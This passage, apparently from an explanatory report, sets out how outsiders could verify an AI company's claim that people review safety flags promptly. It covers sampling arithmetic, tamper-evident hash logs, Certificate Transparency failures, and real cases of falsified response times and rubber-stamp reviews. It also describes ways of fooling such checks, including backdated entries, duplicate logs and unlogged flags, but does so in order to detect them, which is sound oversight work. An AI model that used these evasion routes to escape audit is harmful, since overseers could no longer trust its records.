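Employees had objected internally before that. In July 2013 a program analyst in Phoenix wrote in an email that it was unfair to call the director's goal a success while veterans waited weeks for someone to phone them and book their first appointment. The email reached Helman. An ethics review that month recommended telling all staff how many people were on the waiting list, but managers didn't publish the number at the time, saying that some clinics were still introducing the list.

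Whistleblowers also raised concerns in Cornwall, and in 2006 staff at another English ambulance service contacted the NHS's counter-fraud investigators. Speaking up can be risky even where the law protects it. The National Audit Office found that Serco's staff feared the consequences despite the company's whistleblowing policy.

Routine checks did much less. VA regional officials reported in January 2012 and again in May 2013 that Phoenix was not following the scheduling rules, but the violations continued. In Cornwall, the local NHS body asked its auditors, RSM Tenon, to check Serco's figures in March 2012. They compared the reported results for 80 cases with the call-handling system and concluded that the figures were accurate. So few records had been altered that a sample of 80 would probably have missed them all. The comparison also could not detect a false time entered in the call-handling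 system, because the report would contain the same false time. Serco's forensic auditors later found the changes by examining all 107,000 interactions, using change logs obtained directly from the software supplier. This took two specialists about six weeks.

Openreach's practices came to light through a customer, Vodafone, which depended on BT's lines. Vodafone submitted a dispute to Ofcom in August 2015, and Ofcom opened its own investigation that November. Vodafone knew when it had ordered each line and when the line arrived. ChatGPT users usually don't know that a flag exists, so there is no obvious equivalent of Vodafone, and outsiders may have to rely more on employees to reveal such practices.

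### What replaced the old figures

The VA kept measuring its own waiting times but changed the incentives and controls. It removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts and withdrew Helman's pay rise and $8,495 award. The inspector general recommended routine internal checks of scheduling accuracy. The VA also turned on an audit trail in its scheduling software nationwide at the request of the investigators, whose work would have been much easier if it had been on from the start.

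Serco also agreed to give the local NHS body its raw data without amendments, and to explain any delay caused by a patient in a separate note. A joint working group now had direct access to the call-handling system and met every two weeks to approve the data behind the reported results. The two employees who had changed the records left the company.

The government changed the start of the ambulance clock to the moment a call reaches the control room, and in April 2011 it made the eight-minute target one of a wider set of indicators. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a later redesign that introduced targets crossing organisational boundaries, including one that 90% of stroke patients should receive clot-dissolving treatment or a first scan within 180 minutes of the emergency call. A similar target for flags would run from the user's message to the company's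 final action, so no team could improve the result by passing a case along.

Ofcom fined BT £42 million, its largest fine at the time, and BT was to pay about £300 million to customers, according to BBC News' *BT fined record £42m for late installations*. Ofcom also had rules on BT's delivery times, one of which allowed BT to take more than 159 working days on no more than 3% of its orders for Ethernet lines, a common type of business line, between April 2016 and March 2017. This percentile limit was precise enough to show a narrow breach, as Ofcom found that BT had exceeded 159 days on 3.18% of the orders. Ofcom imposed no penalty because the margin was so small and service had improved.

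The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a US federal agency, replaced nursing homes' own reports of their staffing levels with payroll-based data. It began collecting the data in 2016 and has used them in its star ratings, which take staffing into account, since April 2018, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Geng and Stevenson (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, found that staffing varied widely from day to day and was low at weekends. Lagasse, in *New data resource reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes*, reports that more than half of homes met the expected level less than 20% of the time.

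These findings don't prove that homes had lied before, since an accurate average can include a badly staffed Sunday. Homes still supply the payroll data, but payroll records are harder to inflate than a staffing estimate because employees rely on them to get paid. An AI company's payroll and shift records could similarly show whether any reviewers were working at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when the company says it decided 40 flags.

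In 2018 CMS began giving the lowest staffing rating to nursing homes with at least seven days in a quarter without a registered nurse. The HHS Office of Inspector General, which oversees federal health programs, found that 27% fewer homes then reported days with no registered nurse, but 7% more reported days on which one was present for less than the required eight hours. The inspector general saw this as a sign of overall improvement, which seems fair, but even with better data, some homes may have added only enough hours to avoid the penalty.

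### Did the targets help?

England's ambulance services did get faster. In the year before star ratings, three services met the eight-minute target for category A calls. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. Over the same period, only one service a year reached 75% of its less urgent calls within eight minutes, which the ratings did not require. The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections to recorded times had raised a service's result by at most 6%, while some services had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin therefore conclude that the gains were mostly real. However, the 6% excludes any gain from regrading calls or starting the clock late.

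The other UK countries adopted the same target without the star ratings. England reached 75% on average from 2003, while Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland stayed below 60%. Studies that Bevan and Hamblin review found a similar pattern in hospital waiting times, which improved dramatically in England under the ratings but at first got worse in Wales and Scotland. One of the studies attributed the improvement partly to large increases in funding, so the ratings may not explain all of it.

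In an experiment in Wisconsin, researchers publicised a ranking of 24 hospitals by quality of care, gave a second group of hospitals their results privately and gave a third group nothing. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve. Their managers didn't expect to lose patients, and later data showed no shift in market share, but the managers were worried about their hospitals' reputations. Publishing review times might push AI companies to review flags faster for the same reason, even if the first figures were rough. But a company that cares about its reputation also has a motive to make the figures look good, and Bevan and Hamblin argue that anyone designing such a system should build in defences against gaming from the start.

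These cases are also a biased sample, since they are known only because something went wrong. They show how self-reported times can be false, but not how often. The ambulance analysis comes closest to giving a rate because it covered every service in England. About a third of the services showed signs of corrected times, and the 2006 audit found that six of 31 had failed to record response times accurately. Both figures come from services under intense pressure, and neither check would have caught every method of misreporting.

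False records don't always mean a bad service. In a national comparison that ended in April 2012, during the period of the altered records, 68% of patients rated Serco's care in Cornwall as good or very good, placing Cornwall 30th out of 151 areas.

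## How many cases must an outsider check?

Serco's figures were first checked against 80 cases, which was too few. A short formula shows by how much, and an outsider can use it to decide how many flags to check at an AI company that allows access to individual cases. If the company refuses access, the outsider can still use its published totals, if there are enough of them, to work out whether the claimed speed is possible.

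### What a clean sample supports

A single late flag disproves the claim that a human reviews every flag within an hour, so an outsider must check every flag to prove it. Any smaller sample could miss a late one. The invented company in the earlier sections had 12,400 flags in October. If exactly one was late, a checker who draws 299 at random has a 2.4% chance of finding it, and would need to draw 11,780 for a 95% chance. Even checking all 12,400 wouldn't cover flags missing from the records.

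A sample can, however, put an upper limit on p, the share of flags that are late. A randomly picked flag is on time with probability 1 − p, so n random picks are all on time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of flags are late, there is about a 37% chance that 100 picks will all be on time, so finding no late flags among 100 is weak evidence that the true share is below 1%. With 299 picks the chance falls just below 5%, so a checker who finds no late flags among them can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are late.

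The sample size for any other limit p is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 clean checks for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each limit is only an upper bound, so the true share after 299 clean checks could be 0.9% or zero.

For samples of more than about 30 with no errors, a shortcut for estimating the highest plausible error rate is to divide three by the number of checks. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of operations without a single death or complication. The auditors in Cornwall could have used it to see that their 80 clean cases ruled out only error rates above roughly 3.7%. The true rate was about 0.2%, so even if every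 alteration had been visible, they would have needed nearly 1,300 cases for a 95% chance of drawing an altered one.

The 95% means that if 1% or more of flags were late, a sample of this size would come back clean less than 5% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out, for a similar audit of false alarms, that this is not the same as a 95% probability that fewer than 1% of flags are late. How much a clean sample should change someone's mind also depends on what they believed before.

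The number of cases an outsider must check also depends on how rare the failures are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from tests of whether AI models produce harmful output, in which a tester wants to know whether a model fails 0.1% of the time or half as often. Running 520 tests without a failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, so a tester who had thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 43% chance. An outsider can therefore learn a good deal from a few hundred checks if a company promises 99% compliance, but very little if it promises 99.9%.

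### When late cases turn up

If the checker finds one late flag among 299, the best estimate of the late share is 0.33%, but the upper limit rises to 1.58%. To find that limit, the checker looks for the value of p at which the chance of seeing one late flag or none is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

With two late flags, the sum also includes the chance of seeing exactly two. This method gives the exact binomial bound, which can be well above the observed rate in small samples. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) gives the example of two failures in 20 tests, where the observed rate is 10% but the upper limit is 28.3%.

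| Late flags found | Upper limit after 299 checks | Upper limit after 2,995 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 1% | Just under 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.09% | 0.21% |

A single late flag in a sample of 299 disproves the claim that every flag is on time, but not the weaker claim that at least 99% are. The checker can no longer be 95% confident that the weaker claim is true, but is far from showing that it is false. If exactly 1% of flags were late, a sample of 299 would contain about three late ones on average. The checker would need to find at least seven to be 95% confident that more than 1% are late, so finding one to six would be inconclusive.

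Finding just one late flag can count slightly in the company's favour. Kaur notes that, when failures are common enough, a single failure is evidence for the safer of two rates, because the worse rate would have produced more. By that calculation, finding one late flag in 299 roughly doubles the odds that the late share is 0.5% rather than 1%.

Requiring a sample with no late flags can also fail companies that keep their promises. A company with 0.5% of its flags late meets a 99% promise, but a sample of 299 would contain at least one late flag 78% of the time. A checker can plan in advance for a larger sample that allows a few late flags. The upper limit on the late rate stays below 1% with one late flag in 473 checks, or two in 628.

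The checker has to choose how many flags to draw before starting. A checker who draws 299, finds one late flag, and then draws another 174 to reach 473 gives the company a second chance to pass. If exactly 1% of the company's flags were late, it would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further rounds would raise that again. Checkers who want to decide as they go can use other statistical methods, which need different formulas.

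The checker also needs a rule for cases that the company can't produce. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many documents meet some criterion, but gives no estimate if more than 20% of the sampled documents are oversized. A 20% limit would be much too generous here, because two missing files could make it impossible to tell a clean result from an inconclusive one. Counting a missing file as late is harsh, but it gives the company a reason to find it.

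### Nights, holidays and rare languages

This arithmetic assumes that the checker picks flags at random from the whole month. A checker who looked at every flag from one quiet Tuesday would have a large sample but learn almost nothing about Saturday night. Random picks solve that problem for the month as a whole, even when the late flags all come from one bad night, but a good result for one month doesn't guarantee that the next will be as good.

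A random sample contains few cases from any small group, but delays seem most likely in such groups. Reviewers are probably scarcer at night and on holidays. A sudden surge in cases, perhaps after an attack in the news, can overwhelm a team that normally copes. Some languages may have only one or two reviewers. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of how large platforms report their moderation in the EU, found that manual moderation often came with longer delays than automated moderation, and on that basis questioned how well platforms handle languages with little data. It also notes that EU law doesn't require platforms to report the language of the content they moderate, so outsiders can't easily check this.

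Suppose that 60 of the invented company's 12,400 flags are in Estonian and that half of those are late. A random sample of 299 flags would contain one or two Estonian ones on average. It has a 23% chance of containing none and a 48% chance of missing all 30 late ones. Those 30 flags are also too few to make the company miss a 99% target on their own, so it could report an excellent overall result even though half of its Estonian flags were late.

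The remedy, which statisticians call stratified sampling, is to divide the flags into groups first and draw a separate random sample from each. The checker should choose the groups before seeing any results, because someone who looks through enough slices of the data will find a bad one by chance. An invented result might look like this:

| Group | Flags in October | Checked | Late | Estimated late flags in the group |
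|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday daytime | 8,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Nights and weekends | 4,000 | 300 | 6 | 80 |
| Hours with a surge | 340 | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Estonian, at any hour | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 12,400 | 760 | 41 | 163 |

Of the 760 flags checked, 41 (5.4%) were late. This overstates the company's overall rate because the checker deliberately took far more than a proportional number from the two worst groups. To correct for this, the checker multiplies the share of late flags in each group by the total number of flags in that group, then adds the results. This gives an estimate of 163 late flags, or 1.3% of all flags.

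This is slightly worse than the promised 99%, but the checker couldn't safely accuse the company of missing its target. Six late flags in 300 is a 2% late share for nights and weekends, but the true share could be 1%. The total would then be 123 late flags, just inside the limit of 124. The total could also be much higher, because nearly 80 daytime flags could have been late even though all 300 checked were on time. The surge result is much clearer. A fifth of the sampled surge flags were late, and a plain sample of 299 would have included only about eight flags from those hours.

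Small groups also need somewhat smaller samples. Darby's report was about how many tests engineers need as a nuclear stockpile shrinks. To be 90% confident that at least 95% of the weapons work, they need 45 tests without a failure if the stockpile is very large, but only 37 if it contains 100 weapons, because each weapon tested leaves fewer that could be faulty. For the 60 Estonian flags, 23 clean checks instead of 29 would give 95% confidence that fewer than 10% were late. But 10% is a weak standard, and with so few flags, reading them all makes more sense.

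Making a separate claim about every group requires more checks. Each clean result has up to a 5% chance of being misleading, so with four groups the chance that at least one misleads could approach 20%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes a standard fix, splitting the 5% between the groups. Each of the four then gets 1.25%, and a checker who wants to rule out a late share of 1% needs 437 clean checks per group instead of 299. The total would be 1,748, if the groups were big enough. That would be a serious project if each case took an hour or two to read, but comparing timestamps takes much less time.

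### Working from totals

An outsider with no case files can still estimate whether a company has enough people to do what it claims. In an invented example, a company receives 12,000 flags a day and a reviewer needs six minutes for each, which makes 1,200 hours of work a day. If each reviewer spends six hours of an eight-hour shift reviewing, the company needs 200 reviewers at work each day. If each works five days a week, it needs 280 on the payroll to cover all seven days, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

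If the company has 50 reviewers at work, they can spend an average of 90 seconds on each flag. Perhaps that is enough for obvious false alarms, but it would be hard to reconcile with the kind of review in context that OpenAI described in April. The outsider couldn't tell whether the reviewers were rushing, software was closing most of the flags or a backlog was growing, but would know that something in the claim needed explaining.

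A team with enough people for the whole day can still miss the time limit, because flags don't arrive evenly. Suppose a smaller team can decide 60 flags an hour and normally receives 50. One evening, 90 an hour arrive. After two hours, the team has received 180 flags and decided 120, so 60 are waiting. If reviewers take the oldest flag first, the last one to arrive waits an hour, which is exactly the limit. The table shows what happens if the surge lasts one hour longer.

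| Hour | New flags | Flags decided | Waiting at the end of the hour | Wait for a flag arriving then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 60 minutes |
| 3 | 90 | 60 | 90 | 90 minutes |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 80 minutes |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 minutes |
| 6 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 minutes |

Every flag that arrives between the end of the second hour and the end of the sixth waits more than an hour. Most of these 240 flags arrive after the surge, because the team then reduces the backlog by only ten flags an hour. If the other 18 hours of the day are normal, the team receives 1,320 flags and has capacity for 1,440. The team looks comfortably staffed on daily totals, even though 18% of its flags are late.

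A sensible team would review the most urgent flags first, which could get all of those reviewed in under an hour. The other flags would then wait longer, so a company that sorts its queue this way has even less reason to claim that it reviews every flag within an hour.

### The totals a company would have to publish

To repeat this arithmetic for a real company, an outsider would need hourly counts of the flags created, the flags decided by people, and the flags closed by software alone, plus the number already open at the start. These figures would show how the backlog changed. To judge whether reviewers could plausibly have made that many decisions, the outsider would also need the number of reviewers working each hour and the average time they spent on a flag. A breakdown by language and urgency would help, since a reviewer who can't read Estonian can't review Estonian flags. The company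 could publish all of this without revealing any conversations, though it might object that attackers could use hourly staffing figures to time their attacks. Publishing those figures a few months late would remove most of that risk.

OpenAI publishes much less. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, it sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. If a person spent six minutes on each, again an invented figure, the work would occupy about 12 reviewers. But the page doesn't give the number of reviewers, their handling times or the number of flags that led to no report, which could be much larger than the number of reports.

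OpenAI publishes some response times under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires online services to report on their content moderation. These are medians, meaning half the cases were finished within the stated time, so they can't show how long the slower half took. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that a median of "0 Hours" means between 1 and 30 minutes, and that the median for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, unweighted by volume. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 reports with a median of 20 hours, and two others have ten reports each with a median of one hour. The published median for the category would be one hour.

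The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine, with extra duties that apply by January 2027. OpenAI will then have to publish moderation reports more often, at least every six months. However, the law, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, requires only very large online "platforms" to report their number of moderators, broken down by language. OpenAI therefore seems not to have to publish this figure for ChatGPT, although it would be the most useful one here. Even that figure would cover six months at a time and wouldn't show who was working at a particular hour of the night.

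Outsiders have already found a lot by comparing totals reported under the same law. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, along with 630 million records of moderation decisions they had sent to a public EU database. TikTok sent no records on 36 days. X sent almost none for the first 56 days, and its median delay between making a decision and sending the record was 30.9 days. These gaps and delays are in reporting, so they don't show how long anyone waited for a review. Some platforms also gave information in their own reports that conflicted with their records in the database.

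YouTube's figures failed an even simpler test, a comparison with population. It reported 47 million average monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues added 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly tourists and reached only 28.5 million. Google, which owns YouTube, said that limits on tracking people across devices might cause some overcounting, although the figures were for signed-in users.

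Outsiders can spot an error like that because the Dutch government, not Google, counts the residents. An AI company's counts of flags, decisions and reviewers all come from its own records, so it could alter those records before adding them up and still publish totals that agree with each other.

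## Can the company's records be trusted to be complete and unaltered?

Sampling works only if the company's list of flags is complete and accurate. Sampling can't find flags that staff deleted or that the software never recorded. It can also miss a false time that appears in every file the checker sees, as in Cornwall.

Ordinary bookkeeping can catch many missing flags and changed times. Cryptography can make it nearly impossible to hide a change made after a certain moment, but it helps much less with flags the company never recorded.

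### Looking for gaps

The simplest safeguard is for the software to number flags in order. The invented company's 12,400 flags for October might then run from 50,001 to 62,400, and deleting one would leave a gap. The company could renumber the remaining flags to hide the gap, so the checker should also look for the original numbers in places that are harder to change, such as old emails and backups. Deleting the newest flags leaves no gap, so the checker needs to know the last number issued.

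Gaps can also be accidental, for example when software crashes after assigning a number but before saving the flag. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that prevents a company from explaining gaps this way. It logs decisions about AI requests, stops working if it fails to save an entry, and, when it restarts, rejects any log with a missing number.

Each flag should get its number at the detector. If flags are numbered only when they join the human review queue, a flag lost before then never gets a number. The checker should therefore match the detector's output against the queue, so that every flag has either one queue entry or a recorded reason for having none. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft specification for logging what AI systems refuse to do, has a similar rule. The system must log each request before any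 safety check begins, and each logged request must have exactly one outcome (a refusal, an answer or an error). But Kamimura points out that if someone removes a request together with its outcome, the remaining records still match.

To catch that, the checker needs a total from a system unrelated to flags. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar check for AI training. A developer would account for every job its data centers ran and show that the jobs add up to the centers' full capacity, leaving no room for a hidden job. For flags, the total could come from the system that counts messages for billing or traffic. If the service handled 900 million messages in a day and the detector's records cover 880 million, the company would have to explain why 20 million are missing.

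The checker can look for changed times by comparing the review records with another team's records, such as those of the account suspensions mentioned earlier. But most flags are probably dismissed, and a dismissal usually leaves no trace in the other team's records. The teams also answer to the same executives, who could in principle order them to make their records agree.

### How a tamper-evident log works

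A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect a later change to the records, even if everyone inside the company helped make that change. It relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 letters and digits. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

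*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a way to date documents using hashes. The owner of a document sends its hash to a time-stamping service, which never sees the document. The service issues a certificate containing a hash that links it to the previous certificate, so inserting a backdated document would mean changing later certificates that other customers already hold.

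In a follow-up paper, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain how to establish when a document was created. To prove that it existed before a given moment, someone must use it to cause an event that others can observe, such as the publication of its hash. Proving that it was created after a given moment requires it to refer to something that nobody could have predicted earlier. The three researchers also arrange the hashes in a tree, so that one published string can cover many documents.

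A company could log flags in the same way. Its software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. The company publishes the root somewhere it can't edit later, such as by sending it to several outside organisations. The root is a commitment, a short string that fixes every entry beneath it without revealing any of them. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.

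### Changing a time and getting caught

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy function that writes the entry as one number, divides it by 9,973 and keeps the remainder. Here are the first four flags from the earlier ten-flag example.

| Flag | Created | Decided | Entry as one number | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | 9:05 | 109000905 | 5988 |
| 2 | 9:10 | 9:35 | 209100935 | 7017 |
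| 3 | 9:20 | 9:32 | 309200932 | 8013 |
| 4 | 9:30 | 13:30 | 409301330 | 9410 |

The company combines two hashes by writing them side by side, dividing again and keeping the remainder. The hashes of flags 1 and 2 form 59887017, which leaves 9125. Those of flags 3 and 4 form 80139410, which leaves 6355. Joining these two remainders gives 91256355, which leaves 3405. The company publishes this final remainder, called the root, that afternoon.

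A week later, a manager changes flag 4's decision time to 10:29, which cuts the recorded wait from four hours to 59 minutes. The entry's hash becomes 9109, the hash for flags 3 and 4 becomes 6054, and the root becomes 3104. A checker who recomputes the root from the altered file gets 3104 instead of the published 3405 and knows something has changed.

The checker can also verify flag 4 without seeing the other flags. The company provides flag 4's entry, the hash of flag 3 (8013) and the combined hash of flags 1 and 2 (9125), and the checker computes the root from these. This is called an inclusion proof. It is short because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below, so a proof for one of 12,400 flags needs at most 14 hashes. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging what AI agents do, cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which the proof for one event in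 a log of 80 million was 3 KB.

The toy function would be useless in practice because a cheat could record flag 4 as created at 9:41 and decided at 10:33, a wait of 52 minutes, and still get 9410. Nobody knows a feasible way to find such a substitute with SHA-256.

Even with a strong hash, the company can change any record before it publishes the root that covers it. If it publishes once a day, in the evening, it has until then to alter the morning's times. If it instead publishes a root every five minutes and logs each flag's creation and decision as separate entries, a decision made at 13:30 but recorded as 10:29 would first appear under the 13:35 root, about three hours after it should have.

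A published root proves that an entry existed by a certain time, but not that the company created it promptly. So even if the company publishes roots frequently, they won't show that it logged a flag late, as staff in Phoenix did with new patients.

### Web certificates and the 24-hour promise

Logs of this kind already operate at a huge scale on the web. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document from a certificate authority. If an authority issues a certificate for a site to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs, where anyone can look for ones that should not exist. Google's Chrome browser accepts a certificate only if it comes with signed receipts from recognised logs.

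*End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains that a log can issue a receipt as soon as a certificate arrives, and must then add the certificate to its tree within a stated maximum delay, conventionally 24 hours. This promise is a response-time claim about every case, with a clear start and finish, and anyone who holds the receipt can check it.

Google continually tests whether logs add certificates within the promised maximum delay. In Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google asks log operators to accept certificates from its delay monitor, so it can submit test certificates and time their arrival in the tree. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), a log must be available 99% of the time but correct 100% of the time, and correctness includes meeting the maximum delay. The Chrome team also checks receipts from real websites'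 certificates.

In March 2025 these checks caught DigiCert, a certificate authority that runs several logs, missing the deadline. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) gives the company's timeline. Google emailed DigiCert about the problem on the evening of 17 March. The operations team heard about it 19 hours later and reported that it hadn't noticed any major problem. The logs had outgrown their databases, and some certificates were several days late. DigiCert's own monitoring had been sending alerts, but nobody acted on those for one log, Nessie2025, until 31 March. The company blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

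The Chrome team retired two of the logs because it kept finding valid receipts for certificates that were not yet in the tree (DeBlasio, 2025, *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*). The next day it retired Nessie2025. Receipts had also shown that this log had lost some certificates altogether (DeBlasio, 2025, *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome*). DigiCert then set a new target of communicating about any incident within one hour.

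Outsiders sometimes notice a problem with a log before its operator does. Ayer (2024), in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation*, emailed Sectigo, another authority, that its log was adding certificates about 28 hours after receiving them. Sectigo replied that it first learned of the problem from this email. It had been recording the relevant measurements but had no effective alert on them.

A log isn't always disqualified for missing the deadline once. The delay in Google's own Aviator log reached 26.2 hours in October 2016, after a flood of submissions. In *Concluding the Aviator Discussion*, Sleevi (2016) announced that Chrome would not disqualify a log for a single incident of this kind. Google closed Aviator to new certificates anyway, to answer suspicions of favouritism. Sleevi did call it unforgivable to show different versions of a log to different people. An AI company's critics could reasonably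 make the same distinction between a late review and a falsified record.

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six of the fatal cases, the log issued a receipt for a certificate but never added the certificate. Ayer recommends that logs issue no receipt until they have signed and stored the updated tree. Newer logs work roughly like this, and Chrome allows them at most one minute between issuing a receipt and adding the certificate.

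A flag log could follow the same rule by adding a flag to the review queue only after its entry is safely stored. This should be fast enough, since Beshane's prototype wrote about 240 entries a second when it waited for each one to reach the disk, and the invented company creates about 17 flags an hour.

### Flags that never reach the log

Certificate Transparency works largely because outsiders have receipts for what they submitted to the log. A certificate authority can notice when a certificate it submitted is missing. For most flags, no one outside the company has a record, so a missing flag would probably go unnoticed.

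Some flags start outside the company. A user who reports a threatening message could get a signed, timestamped receipt and later ask for proof that the report is in the log. A checker who plants test conversations would also know of some flags the log should contain. Neither method would cover the ordinary case, in which software flags a real user's conversation. Kamimura accepts this limit for refusals and states that the specification can't detect an AI system that bypasses logging entirely.

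The log also doesn't show whether an entry was true when the company wrote it. If a reviewer clicks "dismiss" at 10:29 without reading anything, the entry accurately records the click, and its hash will continue to match. Beshane's prototype commits to the times and identities that other software supplies without authenticating them.

A dishonest company could also keep two logs, giving a regulator the root of one and the public the root of the other. Each log would pass every test if checked on its own. To guard against this, recipients can compare roots, or independent witnesses can sign each root after checking that it extends the last one they saw.

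When a log contains contradictory evidence, the operator's explanation matters less. In May 2026 Ayer found certificate log entries whose timestamps implied a missed deadline, but the operator said it had never sent out the receipts. In *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, Ayer (2026) argued that the operator's signature on the tree was proof enough, because "we don't trust the word of log operators; we trust cryptographic proof". Ayer also warned that demanding the receipts would make backdated entries very hard to prove. The same argument would apply to the decision recorded as 10:29 that first appears under the 13:35 root.

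### Keeping conversations out of the log

Conversations about suicide or violence can't be made public like the certificates in a web log, but a log entry can hold a hash of the conversation instead of its text, along with the flag's number and times. The company can publish only the log's root. A checker with permission to read a conversation can hash it and confirm that the result matches the hash in the entry.

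A hash hides data well only if the data is hard to guess, as long, unpredictable text is. The proof for flag 4 gave the checker the hash of flag 3. If flag 3's entry contains only its number and two times from a single day, there are about a million possibilities, which an ordinary computer could try in seconds. Kamimura warns of a similar attack, in which someone hashes a list of likely prompts and looks for matches. The usual remedy is to add a long, secret random number to the data before hashing it. If the company later has to delete a conversation, it can delete the text and the random number but keep the rest of the entry, so the times remain checkable.

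A company could start with flags about its own models in training, where privacy is less of an obstacle because no user's conversation is involved.

### Proposals for AI companies

These designs are mostly unimplemented. Kamimura's draft, last revised on 24 October 2026, lists only a proof of concept from the organisation that wrote it and no known outside implementations. The draft covers refusals. An entry can note that a human reviewer was involved, but the draft sets no time limit for review.

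*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CORDE, that goes further towards preventing missing entries. CORDE runs the AI model inside hardware that hides conversations even from the company operating it. The software releases user data only after logging exactly what it is releasing, to whom and why. Users can check that the company is running the expected software and that this software writes to the same log they are reading, which prevents the trick with two logs. In a test with AI agents that often called outside services, logging made tasks take 0.44% longer.

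If an AI company sent flagged conversations to its reviewers through a system like CORDE, it couldn't show them a conversation without creating a log entry. The entry would also give the earliest time a reviewer could have read the conversation, so the company couldn't claim an earlier decision. But the system would not log flags that stayed inside the protected hardware and were never sent to a reviewer, and those may matter most. CORDE also lets users inspect entries about their own data, which would tell someone planning an attack that the company had noticed. A company using it to review threats would probably need to delay that access, or let an independent checker inspect those entries first.

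## How could an outsider tell that a person really reviewed a flag?

Even an unaltered log doesn't show whether a reviewer read a conversation before dismissing the flag. A reviewer can select fifty flags and dismiss them all at once, or open them one by one and press whichever button the software recommends. A language model can also read the conversation and write the reasons for a decision, so that a person only has to sign it. This is probably the hardest case to spot, because the file contains a specific, sensible explanation that looks like proof that the reviewer read the conversation.

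In each case a person takes part, but the outcome would be the same without them. Health insurers, mortgage lenders and Uber have all been accused of reviewing cases this way.

### Cigna's batches

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. For some cheaper tests and treatments, the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). It compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of those Cigna accepted for that procedure, and sent mismatches to a company doctor to deny.

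ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors signed claim denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

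Cigna disputes this. It told ProPublica that the system was built to speed up payment for routine screenings. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by patients, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

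An outsider can roughly check review times without relying on the disputed figure. According to a company scorecard, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Working eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, and doing nothing else, the doctor would have had just under ten seconds per claim. That might be enough time to compare two codes, but not to read a medical file. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what a review has to include. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

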